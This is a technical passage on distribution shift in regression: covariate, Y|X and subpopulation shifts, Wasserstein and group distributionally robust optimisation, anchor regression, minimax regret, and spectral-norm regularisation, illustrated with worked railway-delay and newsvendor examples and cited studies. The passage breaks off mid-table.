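A joint distribution of features and response has two parts: how often each combination of features occurs, and how the response varies for given features. Covariate shift changes only the first part, while a Y|X shift changes the second. Subpopulation shift changes the shares of groups within the population.

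Suppose a model predicts a train's delay by multiplying the day's rainfall in centimetres by a slope. The true delay in minutes is the square of the rainfall, and in the source, half the days have 1 cm of rain and half have 2 cm. Least squares gives a slope of 1.8 and a mean squared error of 0.4. There is a covariate shift if every day in the target has 2 cm of rain. The best slope is then 2, and the least-squares fit has a regret of 0.16. There is a Y|X shift if rainfall is unchanged but better drainage halves the delay for every amount of rain. The best slope is then 0.9, and the regret is 2.025.

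The covariate shift does harm only because a straight line cannot fit the curve. If the true relation were linear, the same slope would be best for every distribution of rainfall, and the shift would only magnify estimation errors where training data are sparse.

Suppose 80 per cent of trains run on a valley line with an average delay of 2 minutes, and 20 per cent run on a mountain line with an average delay of 6 minutes. A new timetable then causes a subpopulation shift by raising the mountain line's share to 50 per cent, so the best single prediction under squared loss rises from 2.8 to 4 minutes. If the line is one of the features, this is also a covariate shift. If the line is not recorded but rainfall is, the same change looks like a Y|X shift, because the typical delay for a given rainfall rises.

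*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of source and target distributions from eight tabular datasets. Y|X shifts were the most common kind, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift.

### Which shifts an ambiguity set contains

Reweighting suits subpopulation shift. The new timetable makes mountain trains 2.5 times as common, so the target distribution lies in the uncertainty set for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) with α = 0.4, and in a chi-square ball of radius 0.28. Reweighting can also change the relation between features and response, but only by making some observed cases more common relative to others, so it cannot introduce values that are absent from the data.

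If a Wasserstein ball lets both features and responses move, a large enough radius will include any target distribution at a finite Wasserstein distance from the ball's centre. The next table gives the smallest order-2 radius needed to include each of three targets in the rainfall example, using Euclidean distance with the variables measured in centimetres and minutes.

| Target | Kind of shift | Reweighting | Smallest Wasserstein radius |
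|---|---|---|---|
| Every day has 2 cm of rain and a 4-minute delay | Covariate | Contains it if weights can double | 2.24 |
| Every day has 3 cm of rain and a 9-minute delay | Covariate | Never contains it | 6.86 |
| Delays halve for every amount of rain | Y\|X | Never contains it | 1.46 |

A robust fit can be worse than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on a target distribution outside its uncertainty set. With unrestricted weights on the two kinds of day, the robust slope is 1.67, which gives both kinds a squared loss of 0.44. Days with 3 cm of rain are outside this set, and on them the robust slope has a squared loss of 16, compared with 12.96 for least squares.

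The Wasserstein ball of radius 2.24 contains the first target, but also distributions in which every delay is 2.24 minutes longer, or 2.24 minutes shorter, for the same rain. It includes displacements in every direction, while a real shift has only one direction. The gap between the worst case and a typical shift grows with the number of features. In ten dimensions, a displacement of fixed length in a random direction typically changes a linear prediction by $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about a third, of the largest possible change, which is the change the worst-case fit guards against.

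If only the features can move, the ball contains none of the three targets at any radius, because all three change the distribution of delays. Such a ball can change a day's rain from 2 cm to 3 cm, but the delay stays at 4 minutes when the true delay would be 9, so the ball represents errors in measuring rain better than it represents wetter weather.

### Bounds on the regret after a shift

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived upper bounds on regret under the target for three methods: ERM, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with an order-1 Wasserstein ball, and robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the analyst chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead of a radius. The loss target $\tau$ is the lowest possible training loss plus $\varepsilon$. The method then finds the model with the smallest number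 $k$ such that

$$\text{risk under }Q\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\qquad\text{for every distribution }Q .$$

A small $k$ means the risk rises slowly as the distribution moves away from the sample. For absolute loss with features that can move freely, the risk can rise by $\|\beta\|_*$ per unit of distance, so robust satisficing picks the coefficients with the smallest dual norm among those whose training loss is at most $\tau$. This is penalised regression with a limit on the loss in place of a penalty weight. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for convex problems, an analyst can match the radius and the loss target so that DRO and robust satisficing give the same model.

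The bounds assume that the data and the loss are bounded and that moving an observation by one unit changes the loss of any model in the class by at most $L$. Let $d$ be the order-1 distance between source and target. Each bound is the sum of the two terms in the table and a remainder.

| Method | Effect of the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,d$ | 0 |
| Wasserstein DRO, radius $\delta$ | $L$ times the distance from the ball to the target | $\Lambda(\delta)$ |
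| Robust satisficing, tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $k\,d$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The ball in the second row is centred on the source, so its distance to the target is $d-\delta$, or zero once the radius $\delta$ reaches $d$. The penalty $\Lambda(\delta)$, which grows with the radius, is the worst-case risk of the source-best model (the one with the lowest source risk) minus its ordinary risk. The remainder contains sampling terms of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the lowest source risk minus the lowest target risk, a difference that no method can influence.

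Without sampling noise, the DRO bound takes four steps. Let $P$ be the distribution in the ball that is closest to the target.

1. The robust model's target risk is at most its risk under $P$ plus $L$ times the distance from $P$ to the target.
2. Its risk under $P$ is at most its worst-case risk.
3. Its worst-case risk is at most that of the source-best model, because the robust model minimises this quantity.
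4. The worst-case risk of the source-best model is the lowest source risk plus $\Lambda(\delta)$.

Subtracting the lowest target risk gives the bound. Earlier bounds only increased with the radius, so they gave no reason to choose a radius larger than zero.

Li and colleagues illustrate the terms with a single observation, in effect a regression with one feature and absolute loss. The coefficient must lie between 0 and 1, and in the source distribution the feature and the response are both always 1. Suppose the feature drifts to 1.5 while the response stays at 1, so $d=0.5$ and $L=1$.

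| Radius | Distance from ball to target | Penalty | Sum | Robust coefficient | Actual target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A larger radius brings the ball closer to the target but raises the penalty by the same amount. The robust coefficient equals the ERM coefficient for every radius below 1, although a coefficient of 2/3 would predict the target perfectly.

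These bounds also do not show which method will have the lowest loss. With a tolerance of 0.6, robust satisficing gives a coefficient of 0.4 and $k=0.4$, so the two terms of its bound add up to 0.8. Its actual loss is 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 of ERM and DRO even though its bound is higher. If the feature drifts down to 0.5 instead, satisficing has the higher loss, at 0.8 compared with 0.5 for the other two.

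More generally, the DRO bound cannot prove that DRO predicts better than ERM, apart from sampling noise. The first two steps of the proof hold for any model, and the third is trivial for the source-best model. The source-best model therefore satisfies the bound at every radius, and it is the model that ERM finds with unlimited data.

### When the size or the direction of the shift is known

Li and colleagues compare DRO and satisficing by giving both the same partial information. If the analyst knows the distance $d$ of the shift but not its direction, the natural radius for DRO is $d$. For satisficing, they set the loss target to the ERM model's highest risk in the same ball. The two penalties are then equal up to sampling noise. The comparison favours DRO because the ball reaches the target distribution, so the DRO bound has no shift term, while the satisficing bound keeps the term $k\,d$.

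If the analyst knows the direction of the shift and guesses its size, the guess defines one hypothetical target distribution. DRO uses the distance to that distribution as its radius, and satisficing uses the ERM model's loss there as its loss target. Satisficing now has the smaller penalty, up to sampling noise, because DRO also guards against every other distribution at that distance. Satisficing also has the smaller shift term if the guess is at most a fraction $1-k/L$ of the true distance. With $k/L=0.4$, the guess must be no more than 60 per cent of the true distance. If the guess is correct or too high, DRO has the smaller shift term and satisficing the smaller penalty, so the bounds do not show which method is better. When the known direction is also the worst one for the source-best model, DRO again has the advantage unless the guess is far too low.

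Simulations of an inventory problem with two products broadly agreed with this. Across shifts of known size in 500 random directions, DRO generally had a lower target loss than satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. When the direction was known but the guessed size was far too low, satisficing could beat DRO if demand rose mainly for the product with the higher shortage cost. The simulations did not involve regression, and their DRO method differed from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues allowed only normal distributions with shifted means, because an unrestricted order-1 ball gives the same order quantities as ERM in this problem.

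### Worst cases over the features only

An analyst who expects covariate shift can keep the relation between features and response fixed and let the opponent reweight only the features. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) considers every subpopulation of features that makes up at least a fraction α of the source. The worst-case risk is then $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(m(x))$, where $m(x)$ is the model's loss for features $x$, averaged over the noise in the response. Ordinary CVaR uses the individual losses instead.

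The individual losses include noise, so ordinary CVaR is at least as large, and it can put most of its weight on observations whose noise happened to be large. In one of their examples, a minority of 15 per cent of cases has a feature $x$ uniform between −1 and 0 and a response of exactly $-x$. In the rest, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the response is $x$ plus standard normal noise. A line through the origin with slope 1 is best for the majority, with an average absolute loss of 0.80 there and 1 in the minority. For this line, the largest 15 per cent of losses average about 1.9, and three quarters of them come from majority cases with unusually large noise. Reweighting only the features gives a worst-case risk of 1.16 and puts 60 per cent of the weight on the minority.

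$m(x)$ is hard to estimate because most datasets contain only one response for each combination of features. Duchi and colleagues assume that $m(x)$ changes smoothly, so they can pool the losses of neighbouring observations and partly average out the noise. A smoothness setting controls the amount of pooling. At one extreme the method becomes ERM, and at the other it becomes joint reweighting of features and responses. The proven rate of convergence slows as the number of features grows, as it does for a Wasserstein ball that must contain the source. In simulations with up to ten features, however, 500 observations were enough for a clear improvement over ERM and joint reweighting on the hardest 5 per cent of feature values. With 50 features it took more than 1,000.

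They also tried the method on real data, training on 1,500 red wines to predict quality scores and testing on white wines. The covariate-only fit had a lower absolute loss than ERM and joint reweighting, on all the white wines and on the hardest fractions. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, so the guarantee does not explain this gain.

If only the location of future cases will change, the analyst can shrink the set by letting the opponent reweight only locations. If unrecorded variables might also alter the relation between features and response, the analyst can enlarge the set by allowing those variables a limited effect on the expected loss. A limit of zero gives the covariate-only method, and a very large limit gives joint reweighting.

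### Known groups

Group DRO narrows the set to mixtures of groups that the analyst has named in advance, such as the valley and mountain lines. The opponent chooses the shares of the groups but cannot select cases within them. A weighted average never exceeds its largest member, so the worst-case risk is simply the largest group risk:

$$\min_\beta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(y-x^\top\beta)\big].$$

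In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out that the method needs each observation's group label during training but not when the model is in use.

If delays on the two railway lines have the same variance, group DRO with squared loss predicts 4 minutes, halfway between the group averages of 2 and 6. ERM predicts 2.8. Under the old timetable, group DRO's mean squared error is 1.44 higher than ERM's. Under the new timetable, with equal shares, group DRO has the lowest possible risk and ERM has a regret of 1.44. Group DRO has the lower error once the mountain line's share exceeds 35 per cent. If the lines had different variances, group DRO's prediction would move towards the average of the noisier line, a problem that regret-based methods address.

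A low training loss in every group does not guarantee a low loss on new data, especially in small groups. Sagawa and colleagues showed this for classification, using neural networks flexible enough to fit all the training data. Such a network has almost no training loss in any group, so it is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. With standard settings, group DRO was hardly better than ERM in the worst group on two of three datasets. Strong norm penalties or early stopping prevented the perfect fit, and group DRO then did much better. The table compares each method's best result across the reported settings.

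| Classification dataset | Smallest group in training | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.0% | 77.7% |

These group DRO models were on average 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points less accurate than the ERM models. A linear regression with more features than observations can also fit every group exactly, so group DRO needs a penalty to make a difference in that case.

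### Anchor regression

Group DRO covers new mixtures of the observed groups but not a group more extreme than any of them. Anchor regression extrapolates. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable $A$, the anchor, that causes differences within the training data and that the other variables do not influence. It could be a location, a period or an experimental batch, and the model does not need it for predictions. Let $r=y-x^\top\beta$ be the residual and $P_Ar$ the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. For a categorical anchor, $P_Ar$ is the mean residual of the category. With all variables centred at zero, the objective is

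$$\min_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big].$$

At $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises models whose average error differs between categories. To compute the fit, the analyst multiplies the category means of the features and response by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the deviations from those means unchanged, and runs least squares.

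Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that this objective is exactly a worst-case risk if a linear causal model generates the data. In training, the anchor adds a vector $MA$ to the features, the response and any hidden variables, and the changes then pass through the system. In the target, a shift $v$ takes the place of $MA$. The objective equals the largest risk over all shifts with

$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top,$$

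where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. With a single anchor, these are shifts in the direction in which the anchor moved the training data, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as its root-mean-square effect there. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* describes γ in the same way, in a 2020 account of the method, as the factor that multiplies the observed heterogeneity.

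In their main example, the anchor is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature is the anchor plus a hidden variable plus noise, and the response is the feature plus twice the hidden variable plus noise. The hidden variable and both noise terms are independent and standard normal. The fitted slope is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. If the feature shifts by $t$ in the target, a slope $\beta$ has risk $(3-\beta)^2+(1-\beta)^2+1+t^2(1-\beta)^2$, which gives the following values.

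| Fit | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1, as in training | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| γ → ∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A high feature value usually indicates a high hidden variable, so slopes above the causal effect of 1 improve predictions as long as the feature does not shift. After a shift, the feature is a misleading guide to the hidden variable. The causal effect stays the same, but the best prediction at a given anchor value $t$ is $2x-t$, so this is a Y|X shift. With γ = 5, the risk is 12 per cent higher than under least squares on the source and 19 per cent lower at a shift of 2.24, the largest in the set. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) also describes the method as trading accuracy on the source for robustness. Group DRO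 minimises the larger of the two anchor groups' risks, but any slope has the same risk in both groups, so here it gives least squares.

The protection covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the anchor had little effect on a variable, even a large γ allows only small shifts in it, and the set does not include changes in the causal coefficients. The true causal coefficient can also do worse than least squares. In another example, where the hidden variable shifts instead of the feature, its risk is higher at every size of shift.

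Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, predicting the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The anchor was a categorical variable, with each day as a category. They split the data into five consecutive blocks and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. With the best γ, about 2, the 90th percentile of the daily mean squared error was 10 per cent lower than under least squares. Values of γ below 1 gave lower errors at the low percentiles, which describe the easy days. They picked these values of γ using the test data, so the 10 per cent reduction is probably somewhat optimistic. They recommend choosing γ by cross-validation that holds out whole days and minimises a high percentile of the daily error. This works only if future days differ from one another in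 much the same way as past ones did.

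## Worst-case risk compared with worst-case regret

A group can have a high risk because the model fits it badly, or because its responses are too noisy for any model to predict well. Group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest group risk, whatever the cause. Regret is a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class could reach on the same distribution, so it excludes the risk that no model in the class can avoid. Minimax regret optimisation minimises the largest regret over the ambiguity set.

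### A punctual line and an erratic line

Suppose trains on one railway line are on time on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Trains on a second line are 2 minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The first line supplies 90 per cent of the training data. A model with squared loss predicts the same delay $c$ for both lines, so its risks are $c^2+1$ and $(c-2)^2+9$. The lowest possible risks are 1 and 9, so its regrets are $c^2$ and $(c-2)^2$.

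| Method | Prediction | Risks (punctual, erratic) | Regrets (punctual, erratic) | Average risk in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | 0.2 | 1.04, 12.24 | 0.04, 3.24 | 2.16 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 2, 10 | 1, 1 | 2.80 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 5, 9 | 4, 0 | 5.40 |

The erratic line has the higher risk for every prediction below 3, so group DRO minimises that line's risk alone. Compared with minimax regret, it lowers the erratic line's risk from 10 to 9 but raises the punctual line's risk from 2 to 5.

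The noise causes this. If the erratic line had a variance of $v$ instead of 9, group DRO would predict $(3+v)/4$ for $v$ between 1 and 5, and 2 for any larger $v$. Yet the variance doesn't change the best prediction for that line. Minimax regret predicts 1 for every $v$.

Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that this holds for regression in general. If the model class contains the true mean response of every group, a model's regret in a group is its average squared distance from that mean response, so the noise does not affect it. They also prove that if a model's regret is at most some limit in every group, it is at most that limit on every mixture of the groups. No single model can have a lower risk in a group than that group's best model, so the lowest risk on a mixture is at least the average of the groups' lowest risks. The regret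 on the mixture is therefore at most the average of the groups' regrets.

For the two lines, minimax regret has a lower risk than ERM when the erratic line's share exceeds 30 per cent. Group DRO has a lower risk than minimax regret only when that share exceeds 75 per cent.

### The argument for minimax regret

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) argues that small regret on every possible target distribution is a better aim than small risk. In its example, the response is always 0.1 under the first distribution and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second. The analyst must predict either 0.3 or 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives a risk of 0.04 under the first distribution and 0.29 under the second. Predicting 0.6 gives risks of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO picks 0.6 because this lowers the largest risk from 0.29 to 0.26, but the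 regret under the first distribution is then 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03.

They also proved guarantees for a finite sample of size $n$. Suppose the loss has a limited range and slope, there are finitely many possible targets, and no kind of case has more than $B$ times its source weight in any target. Then the fitted model's largest regret is within order $B/\sqrt n$ of the lowest achievable value. For squared loss and a convex model class, this gap shrinks to order $B/n$ if some model has almost no regret on any target. DRO's largest risk can approach its minimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, even for squared loss. Regret is easier to estimate because it compares two models on the same data, so much of the noise cancels.

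Agarwal and Zhang also compare upper bounds for targets that share a mean but have different variances. For each target, their bound on the risk of minimax regret includes that target's own variance, while their bound for DRO includes the largest variance among all the targets. This comparison makes DRO look worse than it is, because both methods would predict the shared mean if they had unlimited data.

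To compute the fit, an analyst starts with equal weights on the possible targets and fits a model by weighted ERM. The analyst then raises the weights of the targets with high regret, refits, and repeats. For the two railway lines, the weights settle at one half each, whereas DRO puts all the weight on the erratic line.

In practice, the analyst must estimate the lowest risk in each group, and this estimate again depends on the noise. With 10 features, 50 observations and a noise variance of 9, the training loss of a group's own least-squares fit is on average 1.8 below the noise variance, so the estimated regret of any fixed model in that group is on average 1.8 too high. If the model class is flexible enough to fit every group perfectly, the lowest training loss is zero in every group, and minimax regret reduces to group DRO.

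Noise is only one example of a loss that no decision can influence. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, describe a merchant who buys newspapers for 0.1 each and sells them for 2. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. With 1,000 observations, the ERM order is 116.6 newspapers, and the DRO order for an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 10 is 111.5. The ERM order earns more than the DRO order under most of the normal distributions in the ball, and its advantage under those distributions is larger than its disadvantage under the others.

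The DRO order also depends on how the merchant defines the loss. Fiechtner and Blanchet use negative profit. The merchant could instead count the cost of leftover papers and missed sales, which differs from negative profit only by a multiple of demand. ERM and minimax regret give the same order for both definitions. With the second definition, the DRO order rises from about 112 to about 137, according to the quantile regression formula.

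Some evidence from outside regression also favours regret. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports simulations that compressed data from several sources into a few dimensions. When the noise differed between sources, minimising the largest regret gave roughly the same solution as without noise. Minimising the largest reconstruction error gave a higher worst-case reconstruction error. The railway example shows how this can happen if the noise affects only the training data. If the erratic line's true delays never varied and the recorded variation came from a faulty clock, the largest risk on the true delays would be 2 for a prediction of 1 and 5 for a prediction of 2.

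### Maximin effects

Regret compares a model with the best model for each group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, compare it with a prediction of zero instead, after centring the response. They assume that the features have the same second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ in every group, while the coefficients $b_g$ differ between groups. The variance that coefficients $\beta$ explain in group $g$ is the reduction in mean squared error relative to predicting zero:

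$$V_g(\beta)=2\beta^\top\Sigma b_g-\beta^\top\Sigma\beta .$$

The noise also cancels for the maximin effects, which are the coefficients that make the smallest explained variance across the groups as large as possible. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that they are the weighted average of the groups' coefficients closest to zero, with $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$ as the squared distance. The method keeps only what helps in every group. With one feature, slopes of 1 and 3 in two groups give a maximin slope of 1, while slopes of −1 and 3 give 0.

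The main example has two independent features, each with variance 1. One feature's coefficient is always 1, and the other's varies evenly between −4 and 6.

| Method | Coefficients | Smallest explained variance | Average explained variance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all data | (1, 1) | −8 | 2 | 25 |
| Maximin effects | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 36 |

Least squares explains more variance on average, but in some groups it does far worse than predicting zero. The maximin fit explains the same amount in every group. Minimax regret gives (1, 1) here, because 1 is halfway between −4 and 6. The choice of benchmark therefore matters a great deal. For the two railway lines, a benchmark of zero leads to a prediction of 0 and gives the erratic line a regret of 4.

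Meinshausen and Bühlmann defend zero as the benchmark because analysts usually want to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. A zero benchmark also protects against unusual groups, since adding a group either leaves the maximin effects unchanged or moves them closer to zero. A benchmark such as the least-squares fit to all the data would be pointless because any departure from it does worse in some group, so the method would return the benchmark itself.

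They tested the method on forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead, with 60 features and more than half a million training observations. Least squares did well early in the training period and much worse on the later test data. The maximin fit, with three consecutive blocks of time as groups, performed about as well on the test data as in training. These results come from a single split of one dataset. The performance measure rescaled all predictions to the same average size, so it does not show whether the maximin predictions had the right size.

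*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) simplified the computation by fitting each group separately and then averaging the fits, with weights that bring the average as close to zero as possible. Freni and colleagues point out that this procedure may not minimise the largest risk if the feature distribution differs between groups.

### Regret in a Wasserstein ball

With a Wasserstein ball in place of a list of groups, the question becomes how much regret a small movement of the data can cause. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, answered it for least squares. They let both features and responses move, and assume an order-2 Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$ between source and target. Let $\hat A[P]$ be the coefficients that a method fits when the source is $P$, and let $R(A,Q)$ be the regret of coefficients $A$ on $Q$. The robust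 regret of the method at $P$ is

$$\sup_{W_2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\max\big\{R(\hat A[P],Q),\;R(\hat A[Q],P)\big\}.$$

In $R(\hat A[P],Q)$, the analyst fits the model to $P$ and uses it on $Q$. The roles are reversed in $R(\hat A[Q],P)$, which covers the case of corrupted training data.

For small $\varepsilon$, the lowest achievable robust regret is approximately $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the problem. With one feature, one response and no intercept, it is

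$$\kappa=1+\beta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the best slope, $\sigma^2$ the residual variance and $s^2$ the mean square of the feature. If all three equal 1, then $\kappa=3$, and a shift of size 0.1 can cause a regret of about 0.03.

A short calculation gives the formula. Let the feature move by $u$ and the response by $w$, with $\mathbb{E}[u^2+w^2]\le\varepsilon^2$, and let $r$ be the residual. To first order, the best slope changes by

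$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[xw]+\mathbb{E}[u(r-\beta x)]}{s^2}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in the best slope is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2+\beta^2s^2}/s^2$ in absolute value. The regret of keeping the old slope is $s^2$ times the square of this change, which is at most $\kappa\varepsilon^2$. The 1 in $\kappa$ comes from movements of the response, and the other two terms come from movements of the feature. The opponent can push the best slope up or down by the same amount, so moving the fitted slope in either direction increases the largest regret.

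With $p$ features and $m$ responses, the best coefficients form a matrix $A$ with one row per response, and the condition number is

$$\kappa=1+\lambda_{\max}\!\left(AA^\top+\frac{\Sigma_E}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_X)}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_E$ and $\Sigma_X$ are the second-moment matrices of the residuals and the features, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_X$ is the mean square of the features in the direction in which they vary least. If two features are readings from thermometers that almost always agree, the difference between them hardly varies, so $\kappa$ is large unless the residuals are tiny.

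For the four observations (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), the slope, residual variance and mean squared feature all equal 1, so $\kappa=3$. The table shows the worst-case risk and regret of several fits for a radius of 0.6.

| Method | Slope | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 3.42 | 1.08 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 3.42 | 1.08 |
| Ridge regression with weight 0.36 | 0.74 | 3.17 | 1.45 |
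| Wasserstein DRO | 0.65 | 3.15 | 1.58 |

The minimax regret criterion does not justify replacing ERM in this example. Compared with ERM, DRO lowers the largest risk by 8 per cent but raises the largest regret by 46 per cent. Ridge regression with the squared radius as its penalty weight lowers the largest risk by almost as much and raises the largest regret by less.

Fiechtner and Blanchet found the same pattern for smooth losses in general. If the ERM solution is unique, the minimax regret solution differs from it by an amount that shrinks faster than the radius, while the DRO solution typically moves in proportion to the radius. They also proved that ERM minimises the largest regret at every radius when the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the data, such as the squared error of a constant prediction. Regression with features does not meet this condition, because the loss multiplies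 coefficients by features.

### When the shift is large

ERM is no longer safe when the shift is large compared with the variation of some feature. Nietert and Kuhn calculated each method's largest robust regret over all problems with a condition number of at most $\kappa$. For $\kappa\ge2$, the results up to constant factors are as follows.

| Method | Largest robust regret |
|---|---|
| ERM | Unlimited |
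| Wasserstein DRO | $\big(\sqrt{\min\{p,m\}}\,\kappa+\sqrt{m\kappa}\big)\varepsilon^2$ |
| Minimax regret | $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ |
| Spectral-norm regularisation | $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ |

No method can improve on the rate $\kappa\varepsilon^2$. Spectral-norm regularisation, which Nietert and Kuhn introduced, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-Ax\|_2^2+\varepsilon^2\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2 .$$

The spectral norm $\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the most that the vector of predictions can change when the features move by one unit of Euclidean distance. With a single response, this norm is the length of the coefficient vector, so the method is ridge regression with weight $\varepsilon^2$, as in the table for the four observations.

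ERM fails when a feature almost vanishes in the source. Let $\varepsilon=1$, and suppose that in the target a feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the response is always zero. Within the allowed distance, an opponent can choose a source where the feature is a hundredth of its target value and the response equals that target value. ERM then fits a slope of 100, which has a regret of 2,500 on the target. Shrinking the feature further would raise the regret without limit, although $\kappa$ is only 1.

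Minimax regret guarantees that the fitted model's regret on the target is at most $16\kappa\varepsilon^2$. To prove this, let $P$ be the reference distribution and $A_P$ its best coefficients. The target lies in the ball around the source, so the fitted model's regret on the target is at most its largest regret in the ball. This largest regret is at most that of $A_P$, because the method minimises the largest regret in the ball. Nietert and Kuhn proved that the regret of $A_P$ on a distribution at distance $t$ from $P$ is at most $4\kappa t^2$. Every distribution in the ball is within $2\varepsilon$ of $P$, so the regret of $A_P$ in the ball is at most $16\kappa\varepsilon^2$.

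For DRO, the same comparison involves risks. Moving the data can increase the risk of $A_P$ in proportion to the noise summed over all responses. This sum can be large even when each response has little noise, which is why the DRO rate depends on $m$.

DRO still reaches the best rate, up to constants, in three situations. The first is when there are few responses, so the dimension-dependent disadvantage does not affect most of the regressions discussed so far, which have one response. The second is when the residuals have a low effective rank, defined as the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_E$ divided by the largest. The effective rank of 200 residuals with equal variance is 200 if they are independent and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The third situation is when the radius is at most a quarter of the features' root mean square in their weakest direction, in which case ERM also reaches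 the best rate.

Nietert and Kuhn designed their synthetic experiments to show the disadvantage. One of the $m$ responses equals its own feature exactly, and each of the others equals its own feature plus noise of variance 1. The corruption multiplies the noiseless response's feature by $m^{-1/4}$. The radius is 1, and $\kappa=3$ for any $m$. The table gives the regret on the uncorrupted distribution when the methods are given the exact corrupted distribution.

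| Method | $m=10$ | $m=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.61 | 7.62 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 1.01 | 8.10 |
| Spectral-norm regularisation | 0.05 | 0.003 |

With $m=200$, the corruption shrinks the feature to about 27 per cent of its size, so a coefficient of 3.76 fits the noiseless response perfectly in the source, although the correct coefficient is 1. DRO keeps 3.76 because the opponent gains more from attacking the 199 noisy responses, and a coefficient of up to about 4.5 on the noiseless one does not increase the worst-case risk. The spectral norm depends on the largest coefficient, which here is the one on the noiseless response. Reducing that coefficient from 3.76 to 1 lowers the penalty from 14.1 to 1 and adds only 0.54 to the source risk.

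In simulations with $10m^2$ observations, the regret of DRO grew with the square root of the dimension, while minimax regret and spectral-norm regularisation showed no such growth. The ranking of the methods depends on the radius the analyst chooses. With $m=200$, spectral-norm regularisation was best for radii below the true corruption budget, and minimax regret was best for most larger ones. For radii far above the budget, ERM had the lowest regret.

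Nietert and Kuhn found a similar but smaller difference in an experiment on network traffic. They predicted hourly bytes from packet counts at up to 268 Czech institutions, after halving one institution's packet counts in the training data. Minimax regret and spectral-norm regularisation had lower regret than DRO and ERM as the number of responses grew. The corruption of the real data was artificial, and they stress that the ranking need not hold in general.

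The methods also differ in computational difficulty. Fiechtner and Blanchet proved that even evaluating the largest regret in a Wasserstein ball is NP-hard for some piecewise linear losses, although DRO remains tractable for them. Nietert and Kuhn found an exact convex formulation of minimax regret for least squares. Spectral-norm regularisation is simpler still, since each iteration takes a gradient step and caps the largest singular values of the coefficient matrix.

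### When absolute risk is the right target

Regret treats all error that the model class cannot remove as unavoidable. The erratic line's variance of 9 might come from snow that the railway does not record. A model without a snow feature would then have low regret on that line but still make large errors. Those errors can cause passengers to miss connections whether or not the model class allowed a better prediction.

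Regret also depends on which other models are in the class. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two possible targets and three models where they consider DRO's choice arguably right. Setting one of the risks in their example to 0.51 gives the following numbers.

| Model | Risk on target 1 | Risk on target 2 | Largest regret |
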